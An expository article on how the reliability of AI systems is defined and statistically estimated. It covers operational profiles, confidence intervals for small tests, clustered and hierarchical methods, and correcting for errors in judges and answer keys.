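# Statistical reliability of AI systems: what it means and how it is estimated

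## What reliability means and what a claim about it must state

Reliability is the ability of a system to perform its required service without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Engineers use the word in this sense for pumps, aircraft and telephone exchanges, and express it as a probability, such as the probability that a reactor's protection system will act when needed or that flight-control software will run for an hour without a catastrophic failure. The same definition applies to AI systems that answer customers, read scans or drive cars. A language model's score of 95% on an exam measures its performance on that exam, but does not by itself establish how often the model will fail a particular group of users over the coming months.

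The official definitions of reliability are broadly similar. The wording above follows the dependability vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) starts from the same vocabulary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same words, taken from the international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or deploy AI. The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to language models.

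Stating reliability as a probability rather than an ability matters because it commits the supplier to a figure that later use can contradict. The NIST framework does not supply that figure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use the framework for the organisational side (who governs, maps, measures and manages the risk) and hold that a reliability claim still needs measured results for the exact configuration in service.

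### The parts of a claim

Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a complete reliability claim. A company runs a language model that answers customers' billing questions but cannot alter their accounts. The company will accept a version of the service only if it can show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure.

The required service here is an adequate answer or a proper referral to a human. A failure is an outcome that falls short of this requirement, but the claim covers only serious failures: materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account data, or a false report that the dispute is over. A demand is one unit of use on which the system can succeed or fail, and here it is a whole conversation rather than a single reply. The conversation ends with an answer, a referral, the customer's departure or a limit on the number of turns,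 and the company has to decide beforehand how to score each ending. Otherwise, one assessor may count a referral as a failure while another does not, and they will report different figures for the same service without either making a mistake.

A reliability claim must also state the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that the system meets in use. For the billing service, the profile covers which disputes customers bring, in which languages and how often. The claim must also identify the oracle, the procedure that decides whether an outcome was a failure. The oracle may be an answer key, a human expert, or a second model acting as judge. It can err, so recorded failures can differ from actual failures. Finally, the claim must state its period of validity. It holds for one version of the service, including its instructions, document store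 and filters, and lapses when the company materially changes any of these or when the customers change.

The unit in which reliability is measured depends on how the system operates. A protection system acts only when something calls on it, so its requirement is a probability of failure per demand. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives this requirement as one in a thousand for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Flight-control software runs continuously, so its requirement is a rate, commonly one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how many demands arrive in an hour. The unit might be a trip, a mile or an hour for a self-driving car, and a reply, a task or a conversation for a language model.

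### From one demand to many

Write P(x) for the probability that the next demand is x, and q(x) for the probability that the system fails on x. The failure probability p is then the sum, over all possible demands, of the two multiplied together:

p = Σ P(x) · q(x)

For a deterministic program, q(x) is either 0 or 1, and p is the share of actual use that falls on inputs where the program fails.

Suppose that a help desk system fails on 0.5% of questions about account balances, 5% of questions about disputes, and 40% of questions about the accounts of deceased customers. If these make up 90%, 9% and 1% of all questions, the overall probability of failure p is 0.0045 + 0.0045 + 0.004, or 1.3%. At another branch with the same system but a mix of 50%, 40% and 10%, p is 6.25%, almost five times as high. Littlewood made this point about operating systems, whose reliability can differ greatly from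 one site to another.

Users rarely care about one demand only. The reliability over N demands, R(N), is the probability that the next N all pass without failure, and if the demands are independent it is

R(N) = (1 − p)^N

If a system fails each task with probability p = 1%, its chance of completing 100 tasks without failure is R(100) = 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Most people would call this system very accurate, but its chance of having had no failures drops below 50% at the 69th task. For a 99% chance of completing 100 tasks without failure, p would have to be about one in ten thousand.

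The formula assumes that demands are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every demand comes from the same operational profile. "Independent" means that the outcome of one demand does not change the chances on another. Coin tosses meet both conditions. The turns of a conversation are not independent, because an early misunderstanding spoils the later answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore define reliability over whole tasks, each in a fresh session without memory of the last. Even separate customers can be affected by the same outage or outdated document. Zhao warns that when failures cluster, 2,000 responses can provide far less information than 2,000 independent trials, and an analyst who ignores this will report too narrow a margin of error.

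### Why a fixed program has a failure probability at all

Probability can describe a program's failures even when the program is deterministic. Such a program does the same thing every time it receives the same input in the same state, so each input either triggers a fault or does not. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) argues that the sequence of failures a user sees is still uncertain. The assessor does not know which untried inputs would trigger a failure, since anyone who knew could repair the fault, and does not know which inputs will come next. Probability expresses both kinds of uncertainty, whether the cause of failure is a worn bearing or a wrong line of code.

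In practice the determinism is often weaker still. Littlewood notes that software failures can be hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions that are difficult to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. Language models also add randomness deliberately, usually by drawing each word from a probability distribution, so q(x) may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This randomness adds uncertainty, but even with all of it switched off, describing a model's reliability would still require a probability p.

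### Many faults, few failures

The classic evidence against judging software by its number of faults is a study that E. N. Adams of IBM published in 1984. Adams examined nine large IBM software products and sorted their faults into eight classes by how long one fault would take, on average, to cause a failure. Unlike most collections of fault reports, his data include usage, because IBM charged its customers by machine usage, as Jones (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* The table gives the figures for the first of the nine products as Littlewood reproduces them. The last column, calculated from the others, gives each class's share of the total failure rate. It is the class's share of faults multiplied by the rate at which one such fault causes a failure, divided by the sum of these products over all classes.

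| Mean time for one fault to cause a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,583 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

A third of the faults cause less than 1% of the failures, while the two most active classes contain under 2% of the faults and cause about two thirds of the failures. The share caused by the most active classes varies between products (one of the nine had no faults in the most active class), but the 5,000-year class causes no more than 1.5% of the failures in any product. These times are for a single machine. Across 5,000 machines, a fault in the 5,000-year class causes a failure about once a year, so a vendor with many customers will receive reports of faults that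 almost no individual customer will ever encounter.

In Zhao's example, removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years on average lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years lowers it by 0.2. A program with many faults can therefore be more reliable than one with few. Debugging also improves reliability more slowly over time, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood analyses, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds.

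Two kinds of testing follow from this, and their results are easy to confuse. Debug testing looks for faults in order to remove them, so the tester picks hard, odd and suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in use, so the tester samples cases as they would occur in use and may well find fewer new faults. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats the manoeuvres the pupil does badly, and acceptance testing to the driving test. A 30% failure rate in debug testing is not an estimate of p, because the tester chose cases that were likely to fail.

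Many AI benchmarks use curated, difficult tasks that do not represent actual use, so their scores do not directly estimate reliability. They remain useful for comparing models. They can also contribute to an estimate of reliability if someone establishes how their mix of tasks relates to actual use and reweights the results accordingly, but reweighting cannot account for kinds of tasks that the benchmark omits.

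### Accuracy, safety and security

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a fixed set of test items. A reliability claim is about future demands from a stated population, so it also needs a measure of uncertainty and an argument that connects the test results to those demands. One minus the accuracy is an estimate of p in the special case where the test items are a random sample of actual use and the oracle is sound.

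Safety concerns harm, whereas reliability concerns every departure from the requirement, harmful or not. A pharmacy assistant that answers all but one in a million queries correctly is reliable, but if that one error is a lethal dose that nobody downstream will catch, the assistant is unsafe for a hospital that handles millions of queries. A railway signal that turns red whenever a sensor reading is in doubt is safe but unreliable, because it may stop trains every day without hurting anyone. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues draw the same distinction and add that the statistics for safety and reliability are identical where every failure is catastrophic, as in some protection systems.

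Security differs from reliability in another way, because an attacker can choose the inputs. The failure probability p weights each input by how often ordinary use produces it. A failure-causing input that occurs once in a trillion demands adds almost nothing to p, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. A low failure probability in ordinary use is therefore no evidence that a system resists attack.

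### Does the definition carry over to language models and agents?

Researchers disagree on whether this framework fits language models and the agents built on them, in which a model plans a series of steps and carries them out with software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) agree that the classical definition is precise but argue that it does not transfer directly to agents, because it presupposes three things that are still ill-defined. Failure is ambiguous, since an agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, or deliver something that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated constraint. The operational profile is open-ended, since an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that no designer listed, so there is no fixed distribution for weighting the failures. The operating conditions also change as the surrounding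 software, data and users change.

They propose to measure behaviour instead, using twelve metrics grouped into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety (in the narrow sense of limited harm when the agent fails). These dimensions recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries. They call this a "working operationalization" and say they are not proposing a new definition. They point out that software engineers also counted defects and estimated failure rates before they had mature theories of either.

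Zhao starts from much the same difficulties but reaches the opposite conclusion, that reliability should keep its existing meaning. A language model is still software, and vague failures, shifting use and dependent outcomes call for more careful modelling. On this view, the assessor should name the users, fix the version and write down what counts as failure. If the exact frequencies of use are unknown, the assessor can use a range of plausible profiles. If the data cannot support a figure, the assessor should report a cautious bound or state that the claim lacks support.

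The two positions differ partly because their proponents have different systems in mind. Zhao writes about language-model services and leaves a full treatment of agents to further research. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who formalize the classical definition for language models, exclude agentic workflows because memory and tool use make each task depend on the ones before. Rabanser and colleagues say they agree with the formal school on direction but differ on sequence, since they want measurement to proceed now, alongside the theory.

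Zhao's position is stronger for a bounded service such as the billing desk, because the company can list the failures it cares about and sample real disputes. The objections do hold for an agent on the open web until someone specifies its use, because a failure probability has no definite meaning without an operational profile. The substitute metrics do not solve this problem. An agent that failed every task on every run would get a perfect score for consistency of outcome, because repeated failure counts as much as repeated success. The metric is designed this way to separate reliability from capability, but a user who wants to know the chance of failure still needs p.

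Pan and colleagues hold that the established methods apply once engineers reinterpret their terms. Exposure may mean miles, task-hours or tool calls, and a repair may mean retraining the model. They also widen the required function to include the reasoning that leads to an answer, so that a correct answer after invalid reasoning counts as a failure, while a justified refusal to answer counts as a success. This requirement is defensible, but judging whether reasoning is sound is usually harder than judging whether its conclusion is right. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives classical and AI definitions of reliability that hardly differ, which supports the view that the definition is not the obstacle. The difficulty it identifies is the word "performance", for which AI has no standard metric.

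*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) extends reliability to the accurate, safe and sustainable functioning of the whole system under "evolving conditions". This is a reasonable list of concerns, but the definition no longer requires the conditions to be stated. Without stated conditions, there is no defined population of demands for a probability to refer to.

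### Confidence bounds, priors and posteriors

An assessor cannot observe p directly and must infer it from a finite number of tests. A claim therefore needs one number for how rarely the system fails and another for how strongly the evidence supports that figure. In the billing example, these are 2.5% and 95%.

The second number is usually an upper confidence bound. The assessor calculates it from the test results by a method that, if the whole test were repeated many times, would give a value at or above the true p at least 95% of the time. The 95% describes how often the method works over those repetitions, not the probability that this particular bound is right. Zhao supposes that the billing tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate meets the 2.5% criterion but the bound does not, so the company should not accept the service on this evidence. This does not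 prove that the true p is above 2.5%, and more tests might either lower the bound or confirm the doubt.

Bayesian statistics assigns a probability distribution to p itself. The assessor starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different values of p seem before the test, and updates it with the test data to get a posterior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. Their prior is equivalent to having already seen two heads and two tails, so the posterior combines five heads with nine tails and has a mean of 5/14, or 0.36. A posterior allows the assessor to say that p lies below some value with 95% probability, a statement that a confidence bound does not support.

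However, the answer depends on the prior, especially when data are few. One remedy is to try several priors and report the range of results. If the prior adds one to three imaginary heads and one to three imaginary tails, the mean for the coin ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43 (the paper reports a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which does not follow from its formula). With a thousand tosses instead of ten, the choice among these priors would make very little difference.

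Uncertainty about p also changes the forecast for a long run of demands. Suppose an assessor considers it equally likely that p is 0.1% or 1.9%. The chance of completing a hundred tasks without failure is 90% in the first case and 15% in the second, so the assessor's forecast should be the average of the two, about 53%. Putting the average p of 1% into the formula would give only 37%. For this reason, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues average R(N) over the whole posterior rather than using a single best estimate of p.

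## Estimating a failure probability from a finite test

Suppose an assessor runs n independent tests, sampled from the operational profile, and f of them fail. The obvious estimate of the failure probability p is the observed share of failures, p̂ = f/n. Another n tests would probably give a slightly different share, and the standard error measures how far such shares typically fall from p.

To derive it, score each failure as 1 and each pass as 0. A single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The assessor does not know p, and so puts p̂ in its place and takes the square root:

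SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores has a nearly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The usual 95% interval is therefore the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or p̂ ± 1.96 × SE. This approximation is adequate for 50 failures in 1,000 tests, where the interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4%.

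The interval is unreliable when there are few failures. If every test passes, p̂ is 0. The standard error is calculated from p̂, so it is also 0, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. But a system with p = 5% passes twenty tests in a row 36% of the time, so twenty passes don't prove that a system never fails. With one failure in twenty tests, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a probability cannot be negative.

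*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both defects in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Tests this small are common because good questions are expensive. Labelling the 510 contracts in one legal benchmark, for example, cost an estimated $2 million. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that draws new samples with replacement from the test results, does not help here because resampling twenty passes always gives twenty passes.

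### Intervals that survive a perfect score

The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error at each candidate value of p instead of at p̂. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed share. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, with z = 1.96,

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

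The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its upper end is the p at which f or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the p at which f or more failures would have a 2.5% chance (or zero, if f = 0). Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true p.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior for p. A uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to the test results. After f failures in n tests, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1, and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. The ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval are also points on Beta distributions. The distribution for the upper end includes the imaginary failure but not the imaginary pass,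 and the one for the lower end includes the pass but not the failure. This moves both ends outward, which makes the interval more cautious.

For a test of twenty items the four methods give these 95% intervals for p:

| Method | No failure in 20 | One failure in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
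| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

The last three hardly differ from one another, and all of them leave room for a failure probability of 16% after a perfect score.

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods by simulation, so the true accuracy was known. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 test sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They measured each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contain the true value, and repeated the simulation five times. At n = 100, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation covered the true value only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their nominal coverage at all sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

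For reliability work, the 92.5% figure overstates the normal interval's coverage, because it averages over accuracies from 0 to 1, most of which are far from the extremes. A system with p = 1% passes every item in a 100-item test 37% of the time. Each time, the normal interval collapses to zero width and misses the true value, which reduces coverage to about 63%. The Beta interval's average coverage is correct by construction, because the simulation draws true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad, and found that Bayesian coverage generally stayed no worse than that of the normal approximation. These results are solid evidence against using the normal interval in small tests, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

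### An acceptance test

Zhao's billing company wants a 95% upper confidence bound below 2.5% before it accepts the service. Only the upper end matters, so the whole 5% error allowance goes to that side, and the Clopper–Pearson bound becomes the p at which f or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. If no conversation fails, the company needs

0.975^n < 0.05

which holds once n exceeds ln 0.05 / ln 0.975 = 118.3. So 119 conversations suffice if none fails. If one fails, the condition has to include the chance of exactly one failure:

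0.975^n + n × 0.025 × 0.975^(n−1) < 0.05

The left side is 5.09% at 187 conversations and 4.99% at 188, so one failure raises the required number of conversations from 119 to 188. The last column of the table gives the chance that a service with a true failure probability of 1%, which is well within the requirement, passes the test.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that a service with p = 1% passes |
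|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |

The shortest test rejects a good service seven times out of ten. A company that expects its service to be good but not perfect should therefore run a longer test, and it should choose the length beforehand. Suppose it plans a test of 119 conversations, sees one failure, then runs 69 more and accepts the service if they all pass. Each stage looks legitimate by itself, but the second chance to pass raises the probability of accepting a service with p = 2.5% from 4.9% to 7.5%.

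The choice of interval also matters more here than in the table of twenty items. A one-sided Wilson bound drops below 2.5% after only 106 conversations without a failure, but a service with p = 2.5% still has a 6.8% chance of passing that test. The normal approximation would accept the service after a single successful conversation. A uniform prior requires 118 conversations, one fewer than Clopper–Pearson. When a contract or a regulator requires 95% confidence, Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice because it guarantees that level, although its interval is wider. The guarantee holds only if the oracle recorded each outcome correctly, which a wrong answer key would prevent. Showing that a failure probability is much smaller than this requires a much larger test.

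### Items that come in groups

All of this assumes independent tests, and many benchmarks break that assumption by design. A reading-comprehension test may ask sixteen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to get several of them wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard remedy from the social sciences to language models. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus the covariances between all pairs. For independent items the covariances are zero. The clustered standard error keeps them for pairs within the same group and drops them for pairs in different groups:

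SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

Here s_i is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. A pair adds to the variance if both scores lie above the average or both lie below it. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the sum is near zero and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as one observation.

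Miller's measurements on Anthropic's models, now of historical interest, showed how much this can matter. Standard errors are in percentage points, except for DROP, where they are in score points out of 100.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
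| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of items, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H has fewer questions per passage and loses far less precision.

The correction doesn't work when no item fails, which is when an acceptance test needs it. Every score then equals the average, so all the products are zero, and both the clustered and the ordinary standard errors are zero. Suppose the billing company tests 120 conversations, five from each of 24 customers, and the service always fails for 2.5% of customers and never for the rest. The chance of a test with no failures is 0.975^24, or 54%, whereas with 119 independent conversations it would be less than 5%. No formula can recover the missing information from 120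 passes, so the company has to sample more customers, ideally with one conversation from each.

The correction also needs a fair number of groups. In simulated small tests with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval reached its nominal coverage. Intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group did, but the simulated data again followed the model's assumptions.

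Resampling methods can also account for groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions for data in which the same individuals wrote several texts. The cluster bootstrap resamples individuals and keeps all their texts. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts within each individual, which gives more cautious intervals. The paper proposes adding an artificial individual to the data before resampling, much as a prior adds imaginary tests. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling the scenarios first, then the environment configurations and finally the runs. Resampling only the runs "dramatically" understates the uncertainty because it leaves out how much the scenarios differ in difficulty.

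### More questions or more runs

Language models answer with some randomness, so evaluators often run each question several times. This creates groups of a special kind, in which all the items are the same question. Write q for the probability that the system fails on a given question. With m independently chosen questions and r runs of each, the average failure rate has variance

Var(q)/m + E[q(1 − q)]/(m × r)

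where E stands for the average over questions. The term with Var(q) reflects differences between questions, and the other term reflects variation between runs of one question. With a single run (r = 1) the two add up to p(1 − p)/m, the formula from the start of this section. More runs shrink only the term for variation between runs, while more questions shrink both.

Miller works out an example in which q, the chance of a correct answer, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Then Var(q) is 1/12 and the average of q(1 − q) is 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, does not overcome this limit. On a true-or-false test, temperature zero turns every chance above one half into certain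 success and every chance below it into certain failure. Var(q) triples to 1/4, and repeated runs no longer reduce the total variance because they all give the same answer.

Counting every run as a new test can make an estimate look more precise than it is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) reports a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, in which the average success rate was 48.25%. The correct standard error for the population of tasks was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as independent tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. This figure kept falling with more runs, even though the test still covered only 20 tasks.

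The same data give another standard error, 2.0 points, if the aim is only to know the success rate on those 20 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as NIST AI 800-3, centres its guidance on the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which the benchmark might have come. Enough runs can determine benchmark accuracy to any desired precision because the questions are fixed, but estimates of generalized accuracy keep the uncertainty from the choice of questions however many runs there are.

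The simple standard error gives an interval that is too wide for benchmark accuracy, while the narrower benchmark interval overstates the precision of an estimate of accuracy on future questions, called generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the guidance, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more relevant to a reliability claim, provided that the benchmark's questions resemble actual use.

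### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which other sciences have long used but AI evaluators rarely do. These models predict the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. In a typical version, the log-odds equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are random draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. Fitting the model to the results of many systems yields estimates of each system's ability and each question's difficulty. The evaluator can calculate generalized accuracy from these estimates.

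Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages. The intervals were widest for the simple average, narrower for averaging over several runs per question, and narrowest for the mixed model.

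This extra precision depends on extra assumptions. If ability and difficulty do not combine as they do in the model, or if the difficulties do not follow the assumed distribution, the intervals may be narrow and wrong. The fitted model allows some checks. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels. This may mean that different questions are hard for people and for AI models, or that the labels were poor.

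The model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. A group of models averaged about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. Compared with the argument task, their results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. The averages don't show this difference, but it affects how to use the rest of a testing budget. Extra runs improve the estimate more on the argument task, and extra questions improve it more on the table task.

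### The hierarchical Bayesian alternative

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, extends the same idea by placing priors on every level. Runs belong to questions, questions to benchmarks, and benchmarks to domains such as coding or reasoning. Each benchmark's success rate is drawn from a distribution for its domain, and each domain's rate is drawn from a distribution for the model. When a benchmark has few results, its estimate therefore also depends on the other benchmarks in its domain and moves towards theirs, which statisticians call partial pooling. The method is meant for expensive agent tests with fewer than about 20 results per group, where normal approximations are least trustworthy.

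In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a model from 2024) answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because there are far more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts the overall rate midway between the two domains. The two estimates differ because they weight the domains differently, although Luettgau and colleagues present theirs as correcting an overestimate. Both are too high for a user whose requests are nine-tenths coding.

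In another example, AI models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents, ten times. On most tasks, they either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model with one success rate for all tasks of the same kind cannot reproduce this pattern. Luettgau and colleagues instead use a beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success rate from a shared distribution, and argue that it describes such data better.

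The priors deserve more scrutiny than the phrase "mildly informative" suggests. In a comparison of two models on four benchmarks, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is about 2.5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. The observed spread was much larger, with one model scoring between 34% and 40% on a coding benchmark and between 75% and 78% on a reading benchmark. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the prior, but twenty might not have been, and the method is meant for small tests. One of the framework's decision rules is also unsound. Under this rule, two models count as equivalent if one model's interval lies wholly inside the other's, but a tiny test produces an interval wide enough to contain almost any other.

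The approach has advantages when the priors are chosen more carefully. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which compares four methods using the same software, reports that the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

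### Predicting the next hundred demands

The same test results also support a forecast of R(N), the chance that the next N demands all pass. Suppose the system has passed 100 independent tests and failed none. With a uniform prior, the posterior density of p is 101(1 − p)^100. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this posterior gives

∫ (1 − p)^N × 101(1 − p)^100 dp = 101 / (101 + N)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. For N = 100 the chance is 101/201, or just over 50%. The shortcut of inserting the posterior mean of p, 1/102, into the formula gives (101/102)^100, or about 37%.

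Both methods give the next demand a 101/102 chance of passing. If it passes, the system has 101 passes behind it, and the chance for the following demand rises to 102/103. The chance keeps rising with each further pass, reaching 200/201 for the hundredth demand. When these hundred fractions are multiplied, nearly everything cancels, leaving 101/201. The shortcut uses 101/102 for all hundred demands, which ignores what the assessor would learn about the system from each pass.

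Most of the posterior probability lies at values of p below the mean, and a few much larger values pull the mean up. Those larger values make a failure-free run very unlikely, but they can lower its average chance only so far because no chance can fall below zero. The many small values of p keep that average up. The gap between the correct average and the shortcut, which uses only the mean of p, grows with the length of the run. For the next 1,000 demands, the correct average chance of no failures is 9%, while the shortcut gives 0.005%.

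When the data contain no failures, the forecast still depends heavily on the prior. Replacing the uniform prior with another common choice, equivalent to adding half a failure and half a pass to the data, raises the chance of completing the next hundred demands without failure from 50% to 71%. A confidence bound requires no prior but gives a much weaker guarantee. After 100 passes, the 95% upper bound on p is 2.95%, and a system with that failure probability would have only a 5% chance of completing the next hundred demands without failure.

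## Errors in deciding what counts as a failure

The intervals and forecasts above treat every recorded failure as real, but in practice an oracle misses some failures and wrongly flags some good answers. When a system rarely fails, false flags matter more than misses because there are far more good answers that could be wrongly flagged.

Suppose 2% of a system's answers are failures, and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 3% of good answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are failures, and the judge flags 180 of them. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 good answers. The observed failure rate is 474 in 10,000, or 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. Judging a million answers would still give about 4.7%, with a narrower confidence interval around the wrong value.

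Knowing the judge's error rates makes it possible to undo the bias. Write c for the share of failures that the judge catches, a for the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, and w for the share of all answers that it flags. Then

w = c × p + a × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (w − a) / (c − a)

In the example this is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.9 − 0.03), which gives the true failure rate of 0.02. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade the answers of other models. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out only when p equals a / (a + 1 − c), which is 23% here. The judge overstates the failure rate when p is below that value and understates it when p is above.

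The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of c and a. If the false-flag rate is really 2% instead of 3%, the corrected failure rate is 3.1%. If it is 4%, the corrected rate is 0.9%, and at 5% the formula gives a negative number. An error of one percentage point in the catch rate changes the result by only about 0.02 points.

People would have to check about 1,100 good answers to estimate the false-flag rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If they instead marked 1,100 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, they would get an interval for p of about 1.2% to 2.8%, narrower than the range of 0.9% to 3.1%. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human marking alone for the same number of human marks. By their formula, to beat human marking, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than 85% of the time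 if half the answers are failures, and more than 98% of the time if 2% are.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in an answer key set a floor under the observed failure rate. Suppose that the key is wrong on 3% of questions and that a system's wrong answers never happen to match the key's mistakes. The observed failure rate is then 0.03 + 0.97p:

| True failure rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% |
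| 5% | 7.9% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% |

Halving the failure rate from 10% to 5% is easy to see in the scores, but a tenfold improvement from 1% to 0.1% lowers the observed rate by less than one percentage point. Errors in the answer key can even make the ranking wrong, because a system that has memorised them from its training data scores higher than one that answers every question correctly.

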